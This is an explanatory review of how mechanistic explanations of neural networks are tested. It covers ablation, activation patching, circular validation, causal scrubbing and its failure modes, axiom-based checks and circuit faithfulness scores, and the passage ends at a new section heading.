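# Circular and independent tests of mechanistic explanations of neural networks

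## How explanations of neural networks are tested, and when a test is circular

Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and what each part computes. Developers write the procedure that trains a network, but training sets the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, and nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to reach its answers. The field tries to recover that method. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace its ancestry to work in the 1980s and early 1990s on what small networks represent. Around 2020, a research programme on image networks began to describe them as "circuits" of understandable parts, and researchers soon applied the idea to language models. The general strategy is older still. Biologists explain an organ by dividing its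 activity into sub-functions and assigning each one to a part, and the philosophers Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that complex networks should be explained in the same way.

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network can look right but be wrong, so researchers test it. Passing a test is weaker evidence for an explanation when a wrong explanation could easily have passed too.

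### Activations, ablation and patching

A language model can continue the text "The capital of France is" with the word "Paris". To do this, it turns each word into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. It then uses the last layer's numbers to compute a score for every word that could come next. The activations of any part of the network are the numbers that part outputs on a given input. Layers contain smaller components that researchers can study or alter separately, such as units, which each output a single number, and attention heads, which move information from one word's position in the text to another's.

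As an invented example, suppose a researcher proposes that an attention head, H, carries the identity of the country from the word "France" to the end of the sentence, and a later layer, L, turns the country into its capital. If this is right, H, L and the connection between them form a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. The researcher's account is a mechanistic explanation, and it has two halves: which parts produce the behaviour, and what each part computes.

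Two kinds of experiment can test it. In an ablation, the researcher replaces H's activation with zeros, with its average over many inputs, or with its activation on some other input, and measures how the score of "Paris" changes. In activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", records H's activation, and inserts it into a run on the sentence about France. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", H's activation helps produce the difference between the model's answers to the two sentences. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two sentences and notes that the swap reveals nothing about what the two runs have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

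Heads and units may also be the wrong pieces to study, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They give each feature a label, such as "France", by looking at the texts on which it is most active. They can then ablate or patch the feature much as they would a head.

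### From "this part matters" to "this part computes X"

Suppose that ablating H lowers the score of "Paris", and that the patch from the Italian sentence produces "Rome". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance, which means that changing a part changes the output, from causal role, which is the operation the part performs. The experiments establish H's relevance but not its role. The results fit the explanation that H carries the country, but they would be the same if the model had already computed the capital's name at the word "Italy" and H carried "Rome" rather than the country.

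To separate the two accounts, the researcher needs an experiment on which they disagree. She could insert H's activation from the Italian sentence into a run on "The currency of Japan is". If H carries the country, the answer should change from "yen" to "euro", and if H carries the name of the capital, it should not. (Even this works only if the same head serves both questions, which is a further assumption.)

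The effect of ablating a component can overstate or understate what that component does, because it also depends on how the rest of the system responds. Hu and colleagues give an example of overstatement from neuroscience. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the singing breaks down at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits further along. In neural networks, ablation can instead understate a component's role. After researchers ablate an attention head, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input.

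*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) offers a standard for judging whether the account of H and L is right. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to a model, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer closely match the model's own. The paper contrasts this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. A printed list of countries and capitals could be behaviourally faithful, since it could reproduce every answer the model gives about capitals, but it would not explain how the model produces those answers.

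Applying the definition also requires an alignment map, a function that matches parts of the network's activations to steps in the explanation. If a step is "country = France", for example, the matching activation is a long list of numbers, and the map specifies which of those numbers, or which combinations of them, represent the country. A researcher who chooses the map badly, or with too few constraints, can find a match even when the network has no such step.

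Sharkey and colleagues describe a three-step cycle in which researchers decompose a network into parts, describe what each part does, and then validate the descriptions, returning to an earlier step if validation fails. They think the field has too often skipped validation and treated hypotheses as conclusions. They take validation to mean checking whether a hypothesis makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. The many tests they list include using a description to predict activations on new inputs or to explain strange failures. Researchers can also replace a part with a handmade version and see whether the network still works, or try their method on a small network whose workings a human wrote. Another test is to put the explanation to practical use, ideally in competition with methods that don't use it. All of these tests rely on predictions, which can come true for reasons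 unrelated to the hypothesis.

### What makes a test circular

A circular test is one that an explanation would probably pass even if it were false. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, defines circular analysis in nearly the same way, as testing a model with a procedure that almost always accepts it and then accepting the model because it passed.

Imagine a hundred proposed explanations, of which twenty are true, so that before any test the chance that a given one is true is 0.2. Let true explanations pass the test 95% of the time; nineteen of the twenty pass. If false explanations pass 80% of the time, sixty-four of the eighty false ones pass as well. Of the eighty-three that passed, nineteen are true, and the chance that any one of them is true has risen only from 0.2 to about 0.23. If false explanations pass just 5% of the time, four get through,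 and the chance rises to 19 in 23, or about 0.83. In general, where *f* is the share of false explanations that pass:

belief after a pass = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × *f*)

| Share of false explanations that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.01 |

The pass rate for true explanations is the same in every row. A researcher who reports only that her explanation passed, or that good explanations generally pass, omits the most important number, which is how often false explanations pass. Combining lax tests adds evidence slowly. It would take about seventeen passes on tests that false explanations pass 80% of the time to match one pass on a test that they pass 5% of the time, and only if the tests erred independently. If the same false explanations pass each time, the later passes add almost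 no evidence.

The value of *f* also depends on which false explanations the researcher considers. If the researcher picks a head at random and claims that it carries the country, the claim will probably fail the test with the patch from Italy. The rival explanation, that H carries the name of the capital, passes the same test every time. Rubinov calls a weak comparison like the random head a strawman model, and illustrates the problem with a made-up hypothesis that the brain works like the cosmos. Brains and universes both consist of billions of nested, interacting elements, so the hypothesis easily beats any comparison that leaves out what neuroscientists already know about neural circuits.

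This idea goes back at least to *Science* (Popper, 1957), a lecture on what separates scientific theories from imitations of them. Popper recalls describing a child's case in 1919 to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings without having seen the child. Popper came to think that Adler's theory could explain any behavior. If one man tries to drown a child and another risks his life to save the child, the theory can explain each act by the man's need to prove that he dares to do it. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted how much starlight would bend near the sun, and the eclipse observations of 1919 could have refuted it. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that we would have expected to fail if we had not known the theory. In the table's terms, *f* has to be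 low. He also held that some theories are more testable than others, and the tests in this field likewise differ in degree.

### Four routes to circularity

A test can be circular because it reuses the data or scores that produced the explanation. For example, a researcher measures how much each attention head affects a model's score for "Paris" over a hundred sentences and keeps the ten heads with the largest effects. She then reports that these ten heads account for most of the score over the same hundred sentences.

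Some of the ten heads will have made the list because of quirks in those particular sentences, and part of their effect would disappear on new ones. Testing on new sentences solves only half the problem. If we use the same score to pick the heads and to test them, a pass shows that they matter for that score but not what their roles are.

Neuroscientists call this "double dipping", and Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed how badly it can mislead. They took brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and performed one of two judgement tasks. Using all the scans, they selected the points in one brain region that responded differently between any two conditions. They then split the data and matched patterns from one half against patterns from the other to decode the type of object and the task. Accuracy was above 90%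 for both, but they got equivalent results when they repeated the analysis on random numbers, because the selection had already used both halves of the data. When they selected the points without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to 50%, the level expected from guessing. On the real scans, accuracy fell to 50% for the task and to about 75% for the type of object, which was still well above chance.

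Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them and could not tell whether another 20 contained one. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares AI interpretability with neuroscience.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as sums of a few dictionary items. Researchers then grade the dictionary by how closely those sums match the original activations, so the method and the test share the assumption that activations are sums of a few items.

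Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that anyone who uses the method is already committed to the theory that features are sparse (few are active at once) and linear (they combine by addition). The grade depends on the same theory, so a good grade is weak evidence for it, and testing on new data does not fix this. The physicist and philosopher Duhem made the general point in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, only a whole group of them together. When Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, many took the result to refute the theory that light consists of particles. Duhem replied that it refuted the combination of that theory and everything physicists had assumed about how matter acts on the particles, so one could keep the particle theory and change another assumption.

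Duhem was writing about failed predictions, but successful ones also depend on the whole group of hypotheses. The patch from Italy tests the claim about H together with the assumptions that the rest of the network works normally around the inserted activation and that the score of "Paris" is a fair measure. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that patching results vary with such choices. A test is circular when it depends on the same mistaken assumption as the explanation, because the shared error makes them agree. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audit published papers for unstated assumptions and distinguish validation from identification.

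Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer an illness from its effects on the whole body, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take out each wheel and inspect it. Like the watchmaker, a researcher has access to every part of a neural network, since she can read and change every number in it. But when components compensate for one another, she has to infer what each one does from its effects on the whole network, as the doctor does with an illness.

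A researcher trains a function to find which combinations of activations stand for "country", adjusting it until swapping those activations between inputs gives the answers her explanation predicts. A powerful enough function can succeed even if the network has no step that represents the country.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues explain a simple version of this problem geometrically. Just as a line can always be drawn between two points on a sheet of paper, a flat boundary in a space of 100 dimensions can always separate 100 data points into two labelled groups. This is true even when both groups come from the same source, so perfect separation is not evidence that the groups differ. In interpretability, several incompatible explanations often fit the evidence equally well, which philosophers call underdetermination. More data of the same kind will not show which explanation is right. *Causality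 is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that this takes additional assumptions or constraints.

**A lenient or well-informed judge.** One person reads the ten texts that most activate a unit and labels the unit "European capitals". A second person reads the same texts and finds the label convincing.

Sharkey and colleagues report that the procedure often yields plausible labels even for directions that researchers picked arbitrarily from the possible combinations of activations, which is a good reason not to judge a label by its plausibility. They also cite an experiment on BERT, a language model from 2018, in which people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Judges who are asked to predict the network's answers from an explanation may instead rely on what they already know. Anyone who knows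 some geography will correctly predict "Paris" whether they are given the account of H and L, a false account, or no account.

### Degrees of circularity, and agreement between unlike methods

Few tests are wholly circular. In the brain-scan analysis, the same faulty selection exaggerated a real effect of object type and produced a false effect of task. Rubinov therefore treats circular results in general as weak evidence of progress, rather than as evidence that there has been none.

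A consistency check can still be worth running if it is able to fail. As the last column of the table shows, failing the test that lets through 80% of false explanations lowers belief in an explanation from 0.2 to 0.06. Passing it hardly changes that belief, so it is a mistake to treat a pass as equally strong evidence. If patching H had no effect on the answer, the researcher would have learned that either the explanation or something in the experiment was wrong.

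Stronger support comes from agreement between methods that would go wrong in different ways. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) made this the basis of validity in psychological testing. Agreement between very similar methods shows that a measurement is reliable, but it takes agreement between very different methods to show that it is valid. In one of the paper's examples, a 1934 study measured character traits in schoolchildren by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13, so the ratings mostly reflected the method of rating.

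Campbell and Fiske drew a second requirement from such cases, that a measure should not agree with measures of other things. If the method that finds "country" in H would find "currency" or "day of the week" there just as readily, its success with "country" is little evidence that "country" is there.

Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers often validate a description by checking whether a second description method gives a matching result. A mismatch shows that something is wrong. A match is weaker evidence the more the methods have in common, and Campbell and Fiske warned that independence is a matter of degree. Two methods that both look for linear directions, use the same sentences and grade by the same score are barely independent.

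## Causal scrubbing: swapping activations that an explanation calls equivalent

The patch from the sentence about Italy tests only one of the many consequences of the explanation of H and L. If H carries only the country, for instance, then its activations on "The capital of France is" and "The tallest mountain in France is" should be interchangeable. Causal scrubbing makes every kind of exchange that an explanation permits, all in the same run, and measures how well the network still performs.

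Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues introduced the method in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The AI safety nonprofit wanted a standard check because researchers were devising new tests for each explanation and judging the results themselves. Causal scrubbing uses a fixed rule to derive the swaps from the explanation, so researchers can't run only the experiments they expect to succeed, though they still choose the explanation, the dataset and the score.

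### How the swaps follow from the explanation

The researcher first draws the network as a graph, in which each node is a computation and each arrow passes one node's result to another. She then draws a second, simpler graph of her explanation, whose nodes compute things a person can understand. Finally, she specifies a correspondence, which matches each node of the explanation to a different node of the network. Wherever the explanation has an arrow between two nodes, the network must have one between the matching nodes. She claims that any part of the network she leaves unmatched is unimportant for the behaviour.

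The correspondence pairs nodes but doesn't specify how their values match. For example, it doesn't specify which numbers in an activation stand for "France", so scrubbing can't check that directly. Scrubbing checks the weaker claim that if a node of the explanation has the same value on two inputs, the matching activations should be interchangeable.

In Redwood Research's example, an input has three numbers and a label, "true" or "false", which the network should predict. Nodes A, B and C feed into a node D, which gives the answer. According to the explanation, A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of them is. C and the third number don't matter.

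For the inputs (5, 6, 7, true) and (8, 0, 4, true), the explanation permits swapping A's activation because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. It doesn't permit swapping B's, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. It permits swapping D's, because each input has at least one number greater than 3. C's activation can come from any input.

The algorithm combines such swaps, starting at the output and working back. One run might go like this (the inputs after the first two are invented):

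1. Draw a reference input, (5, 6, 7, true). Only its label will count in the end.
2. On this input, D's value should be "yes". Draw another input on which it should also be "yes", such as (8, 0, 4, true).
3. On the new input, A should be "yes" and B "no". For A, draw any input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 1, 9, true). For B, draw any input whose second number is not, such as (1, 2, 6, false). For C, draw any input.
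4. Compute A from the 4 and B from the 2, filling in the numbers that shouldn't matter to them from other random inputs.
5. Feed the results into D, and compare the network's answer with the label "true".

If the explanation is right, D receives one "yes" and one "no" and still answers "true". If A really checks whether the first number is greater than 5, the 4 produces a "no" and the answer will probably be wrong. The algorithm repeats this many times with new random draws. Because each path through the network gets its own inputs, computation can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

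The score is based on the network's loss, a number that is lower when its predictions are better:

share recovered = 1 − (scrubbed loss − original loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

For the baseline, the researchers usually shuffle the labels, so that the network's answers are unrelated to the questions. An explanation under which nothing matters recovers 0%, while one under which every detail of the input matters automatically recovers 100%, because it permits no real swaps. The result isn't a true fraction, since it can also fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

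### Why the replacements come from other inputs

Redwood Research argues that ablation with zeros or averages tests the wrong claim. A researcher who leaves a component out of an explanation usually means that its activation carries no information relevant to the behaviour, not that the network would work just as well without the component. The network may still rely on the activation having its usual size and spread. An activation taken from another, randomly chosen input keeps those properties and loses only its connection to the present input.

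Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average, which may never occur on a real input. If it never does, training hasn't constrained how later layers respond to it. Suppose the average happens to raise a network's numerical estimates. The ablation will then appear to improve the network on data where its estimates are usually too low and to harm it on data where they are usually too high, even if the component is irrelevant in both cases.

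Ablating a component with zeros can hide its importance. Some training procedures switch off random parts of a network as it learns, and the network may develop a backup that takes over when a certain component outputs zero. The zeros then trigger the backup, which makes the component look unnecessary. Replacing the component's activation with one from another input doesn't trigger the backup, so performance falls as it should.

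### Scores for a parenthesis checker and for induction heads

The researchers had already worked out by hand how a small network decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced (for example, "(())" is balanced but "())(" is not). In their account, two attention heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind. A third head checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero, and "())(" fails this check.

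Redwood Research then added claims about where the heads get their information. The explanation recovered 88% of performance with details about the first two heads, 84% with details about the third head instead, and 72% with all the details together. A more specific explanation permits more swaps, and the full version combined up to 51 different inputs in one run. Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was reasonably accurate but subtly wrong in several ways.

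The 72% figure is hard to interpret. The intact network had a loss of 0.0003, the shuffled baseline 4.30, and the fully scrubbed network 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have had a loss of 0.57, which is better than the scrubbed network's. The percentage looks good because the baseline is a very confident network whose answers no longer match the strings, which produces a very high loss. One of the researchers pointed this out after publication, but expected that recalibrating the scrubbed network's answers would alone make it much better than the constant guess.

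However, the test can give a nearly correct explanation a low score. The third head responds to a sign of imbalance at any position in the string, and scrubbing draws a separate input for each position. If the explanation were right 98% of the time at each of 40 positions, with independent errors, it would be right at all 40 only about 45% of the time.

The second application was to induction heads, which help a language model continue sequences that have appeared before. If a text has mentioned "Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs. Durs", an induction head retrieves what followed "Durs" the first time and raises the score of "ley". An attention head uses three kinds of information: a query from the current position, a key from each earlier position that is compared with the query, and a value that is copied from the positions that match. In the standard account, the queries and values come straight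 from the pieces of text at their positions. The keys come from a head in the first layer that records which piece of text came just before each position.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a companion post, tests this account on a small two-layer model. Running the model's induction heads on unrelated text raised its loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Scrubbing the values alone recovered 90% of this 0.053 gap, the keys alone 79% and the queries alone 51%, but scrubbing all three together recovered only 35%. Some of the scientists who had first described induction heads guessed scores in roughly the right range when they heard about the experiment, which suggests that they already thought the standard account was incomplete.

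The researchers then revised the explanation five times:

| Version | What changed | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard account | | 35% |
| Revision 1 | All first-layer heads contribute, through their average attention to nearby text | 62% |
| Revision 2 | Queries and keys use the last three pieces of text | 76% |
| Revision 3 | The most troublesome first-layer heads go unscrubbed | 91% |
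| Revision 4 | Instead, three of those heads act on the queries as if they attended only to the current piece | 86% |
| Revision 5 | The head that records the previous piece behaves differently near certain words and punctuation | 89% |

### Revising an explanation while watching its score

The researchers used the score to guide these revisions and computed every score on the same selection of text with the same replacement texts. The most informative number in the table is therefore the 35% for the standard account, which existed before anyone ran the test and failed it.

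The 89% is weaker evidence for the final account because some of the rise could come from fitting the explanation to quirks of that selection, as with the ten attention heads in the earlier example. This effect is probably small, since the researchers made only five revisions, most of them prompted by what they saw the heads doing. Testing the final account on new text would reveal any such effect.

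A larger problem is that a researcher can always raise the score, eventually to 100%, by claiming less. Revisions 1 to 3 mostly let more information through, and revision 3 did so by exempting several heads from the test. The researchers were unhappy with how vague revision 3 was and went on to revision 4, which is more specific but scores slightly lower. The comparison between revision 4 and the standard account is still hard to interpret, because the two differ in specificity as well as accuracy, and the method doesn't measure specificity.

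The share recovered also depends on the choice of text. The researchers kept only passages ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. The share was lower when they ran the same experiments on all text.

A fairer use of the score is to test an explanation that researchers built by other means. Variengien did this with a circuit that he and others had proposed in the language model GPT-2 small. The circuit identifies which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. By the original paper's faithfulness measure, it accounted for 87% of the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. Under causal scrubbing it accounted for 50% of the gap, and a stricter version of the explanation accounted for 22%. The results varied so much between sentences that the standard deviations were larger than the averages.

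Variengien attributed the difference partly to resampling, which did more damage here than using averages, and partly to scrubbing's stricter treatment of connections between heads. He thought less of the explanation afterwards but did not strongly question the paper's claims.

### How false explanations pass

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, ran the method on small hand-built computations whose correct explanation they knew. One computation added four digits in a fixed order. They tested 24 explanations, each with a different order of addition. The correct order gave a scrubbed loss of 0, against a baseline of 68.2, and the loss rose with the number of steps an explanation got wrong. So scrubbing rejects many false explanations, but it fails to reject one when the swaps the explanation permits leave the average loss unchanged, which can happen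 in several ways.

When two properties always occur together in the dataset, explanations based on either one permit the same swaps and get the same score. For example, every country in a set of questions about capitals has exactly one capital, so the test cannot distinguish "H carries the country" from "H carries the name of the capital". Partial correlation can also let an incomplete explanation score well. In an early version of the parenthesis explanation, the first two heads checked only for equal numbers of open and closed parentheses. This recovered 88%, and there was no way to tell from that score alone that a check was missing. Adding the check that the string starts with an open parenthesis raised the share to 93%.

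A claim may also go untested for lack of data. Suppose that an explanation permits swaps only between texts with the same first name in the same three places, and the dataset contains only one such text. The algorithm can then only swap the text with itself, so the explanation can't fail.

Some explanations are too coarse to distinguish between two algorithms. Scheurer and colleagues built a computation that takes two numbers, finds the reciprocal of each, and checks whether the first reciprocal is smaller. They explained it as checking whether the first number is larger. The two checks always agree on positive numbers, and the scrubbed loss was 0. The explanation describes the inputs and outputs correctly but is misleading about the mechanism. Similarly, "this part sorts a list" is compatible with any sorting algorithm. Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, replied that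 this holds only while the explanation treats sorting as a single step. If the researcher divides sorting into the steps of one particular algorithm and the network uses another, the explanation can fail the test.

An explanation can also score better by omitting components that hurt the network's performance. A network may have a rule of thumb that works only sometimes, along with components that suppress the rule when it doesn't apply. On a dataset where the rule always works, suppressing it only hurts performance. If the explanation omits the suppressing components, scrubbing replaces their activations with random ones and performance improves. This improvement can hide the loss from wrongly omitting other components. Redwood Research gives an example from GPT-2 small, in which certain heads push the output away from the correct name.

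Swaps can remove harmful noise as well. If two signals vary together, drawing them from separate inputs makes their sum less variable, just as the average of two measurements varies less than a single one. In the parenthesis checker, the researchers split the third head's input into several terms and drew each from a different string. This made the explanation more specific, yet the share recovered rose from 77% to 84%. The researchers judged the gain illegitimate because the same explanation also allowed drawing the terms together, which gave the lower figure.

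In extreme cases, the swaps an explanation permits can give the network correct answers that it could not compute itself. Suppose a model has to name the last digit of a scrambled binary number but cannot unscramble it. In easy rounds it earns 2 points for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. In hard rounds it earns 10 or loses 20. It can decline to answer in any round and score 0. The best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points if both kinds of round are equally common. Suppose someone claims that the model computes the correct answer in hard rounds. This claim permits swapping a hard round with an easy one in which the model happened to guess the hard round's correct digit. The scrubbed model then gives the correct answer in half of the hard rounds, and its average rises to about 2.6 points.

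An explanation can also pass through what Scheurer and colleagues call cancellation, where scrubbing makes the network better on some inputs and worse on others, and the changes balance out. In their simplest case, an input is a pair of bits and the correct answer is their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The model is bad at this task because it always returns the first bit, but according to the explanation it returns the second.

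According to this explanation, any two inputs with the same second bit are interchangeable. The algorithm therefore keeps the second bit and draws the first at random, so the model's output is 0 or 1 with equal probability on every input:

| Input | Correct answer | Model's output | Error before scrubbing | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
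| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average error stays at 0.5, although the explanation specifies the wrong bit and does not match the model on half the inputs. In a simulation with 10,000 draws, the scrubbed error was 0.51.

This model does no better than chance, so even the explanation that nothing matters would leave its error unchanged. Scheurer and colleagues therefore give a second case, where the model does better than chance. It adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is either −1 or 1, but its answer is always 2 too high, so its average error is 2, compared with 6 for random labels. The false explanation is that the last number doesn't matter. Scrubbing then replaces a 1 with a −1 a quarter of the time, which corrects the answer. Another quarter of the time it replaces a −1 with a 1, which raises the error to 4, and otherwise it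 changes nothing. The average error is still 2, so the explanation recovers 100%. Errors can cancel like this only if scrubbing repairs some of them, so cancellation is more likely when the network performs poorly on the task.

### Looking beyond the average

One remedy for cancellation is to compare the losses input by input. In the XOR case the error changes on all four inputs, so the false explanation fails. Scheurer and colleagues recommend this comparison, and the method's inventors told them they had begun using it. In the discussion of the post, a defender of the average replied that some of a network's behaviour is noise. A network that stores several features in one unit makes small errors when the features interfere with one another. An explanation of why the network performs well doesn't have to reproduce each of those errors, but in an input-by-input comparison it would score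 worse for omitting them.

Shlegeris proposed letting an adversary add whatever detail to the explanation changes the score most. Each added detail forbids some of the swaps that the explanation permits. If the original explanation is right, the score should be the same whichever of its permitted swaps are made. In the XOR case, an adversary could permit swaps only between 00 and 10, the two inputs that the model gets right. The average error on those two would rise from 0 to 0.5 while the error on the other two stayed at 1. The overall average would therefore rise from 0.5 to 0.75, showing that the explanation is false.

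The same procedure would catch the illegitimate gain in the parenthesis checker, because the adversary could require the terms to be sampled together. The method's inventors didn't know how to handle an adversary who rewrites the network's graph in a form that doesn't fit the original explanation, and they considered this a serious gap.

Shlegeris also came to regret describing causal scrubbing as a test of explanations. He now prefers to say that it computes a prediction that all the permitted swaps will preserve the network's average performance. A false explanation can lead to a true prediction, so passing doesn't establish that the explanation is right. A failure is harder to dismiss, and Shlegeris had little sympathy for the complaint that the method sets too high a standard. Anyone who claims that a network has a certain structure is committed to accepting the swaps that the structure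 permits. More swaps, and more drastic ones, make the prediction riskier in Popper's sense.

### Why few researchers adopted it

In a retrospective comment on Redwood Research's post, Shlegeris called the work a solid intellectual contribution with low impact. He suspected few people had built on it because causal scrubbing is somewhat annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, so researchers have little reason to persist. He also thought the field cared too little about whether its explanations were faithful. In his view, the group had failed to convince many people that a low score revealed an important error.

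The group abandoned interpretability within months, partly because of the low scores. Shlegeris doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of anything larger than a toy model, and would rather judge methods by how well they perform on practical tasks.

Another commenter replied that people had used causal scrubbing with some success on very small models. The commenter's own version of the test had largely confirmed a published explanation of how a small network does modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock).

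In 2026, Barez and colleagues still name causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate causal claims about circuits, though a well-known standard may still seldom be applied.

Researchers who do apply causal scrubbing have no agreed way to interpret an intermediate score. One of the method's inventors wrote some months after publication that his biggest regret was having thought he knew what the numbers meant. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but at the scores the group found, he couldn't tell whether the explanations were mostly right with small omissions or too incomplete to be useful.

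### Checking each step against the network

Causal scrubbing measures only the network's final output, so a network could pass the test even if its intermediate steps differ from those in the explanation. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose comparing the steps themselves. They borrow from abstract interpretation, a computer science technique for analysing a program using a simpler approximation of it.

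The network and the explanation each consist of the same number of steps. For every step, the researcher supplies two translations. One, written α, turns the network's activations into the explanation's terms, such as "country = France". The other, written γ, turns those terms back into activations. The explanation then has to satisfy four axioms:

| | One step at a time | All steps up to that point |
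|---|---|---|
| **Compare internal values** | Axiom 2: start from the network's own previous activation, translated, and apply one step of the explanation | Axiom 1: run the explanation from the input |
| **Compare final outputs** | Axiom 4: replace one step of the network with the explanation's step | Axiom 3: replace all the network's steps so far |

Each comparison has to agree on all but a small share of inputs, ε. If *t* stands for the network's first *i* steps and *h* for the explanation's, Axiom 1 requires that

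probability that α(*t*(*x*)) = *h*(α(*x*)) is at least 1 − ε

for an input *x* drawn at random, where each α is the translation for the activations at that point. To estimate ε, a researcher counts the disagreements on a set of test inputs and calculates a confidence interval. The count requires values that are either equal or not, so the explanation has to work with discrete terms.

An explanation can do well on each step but badly as a whole, because small errors accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues therefore treat the cumulative checks as separate requirements.

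These axioms reject the false explanation in the XOR case. They compare the explanation's answer with the network's on each input, without reference to the correct answer, so disagreements can't cancel out in an average. The network returns the first bit, so the explanation "returns the second bit" disagrees with it on 01 and 10, an error rate of 50%.

The first case study is again modular addition. Nanda and colleagues explained a modular addition network in 2023, with evidence similar to what Axioms 2 and 4 require, but they did not test whether errors build up over several steps. Palumbo and colleagues add the missing checks and present evidence that the explanation satisfies all four axioms. This is a stronger result than passing the original tests again, because an explanation with accumulating errors could have passed those and failed the new ones.

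For the second study, they trained a two-layer network to solve a logic problem called 2-SAT. The input is a formula such as "(*a* or *b*) and (*b* or not *c*)", and the network has to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. Each formula had ten clauses and at most five variables, so there were at most 32 assignments to try. The network reached 99.76% accuracy on formulas it hadn't seen.

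According to their explanation, the first layer parses the formula into clauses and the second tests different assignments. They worked out the first layer by examining which parts of the formula its attention head draws on. This wasn't enough for the second layer, so they used decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, to learn rules that fit its behaviour. They split the formulas for this analysis into a training set and a test set, which guards against rules that fit only the formulas they were learned from. They again report that the explanation satisfies the axioms.

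The researcher still chooses the steps and the translations. If she describes the comparison of reciprocals as one step, the misleading explanation still passes. The axioms also don't distinguish between the two accounts of H. Looking up the capital converts any translation that maps H's activation to "France" into one that maps it to "Paris", and the lookup works equally well in reverse, so if one account satisfies all four axioms, the other does too. Palumbo and colleagues describe the axioms as necessary, but perhaps not always sufficient.

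## Faithfulness scores for circuits

Researchers usually test circuits with a simpler method than causal scrubbing. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the network's behaviour remains. This measure, called a faithfulness score, depends only on which components the circuit contains, so a researcher could misdescribe the role of every head without changing the score.

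### A worked example

The score that a language model gives each possible next word is called a logit. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the logit of "Mary" should be higher than the logit of "John". The difference between the two measures how well the model does. Take these invented logits:

| | "Mary" | "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 15.0 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
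| Circuit only | 13.5 | 10.2 | 3.3 |
| Everything ablated | 10.5 | 10.0 | 0.5 |

Even with everything ablated, the model slightly favours "Mary", perhaps because it is the more common name. The circuit shouldn't get credit for this, so a normalised score subtracts it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use this version:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated) = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8

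A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than a fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means that it matches the full model. Scores can exceed 1. If the circuit left out a head that lowers the logit of "Mary", its logit difference might rise to 4.5 and its score to 1.14. The score depends only on this difference. Lowering both of the circuit's logits by 5 would leave its score at 0.8, though the model would then be much less likely to name either person.

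### The circuit for indirect object identification

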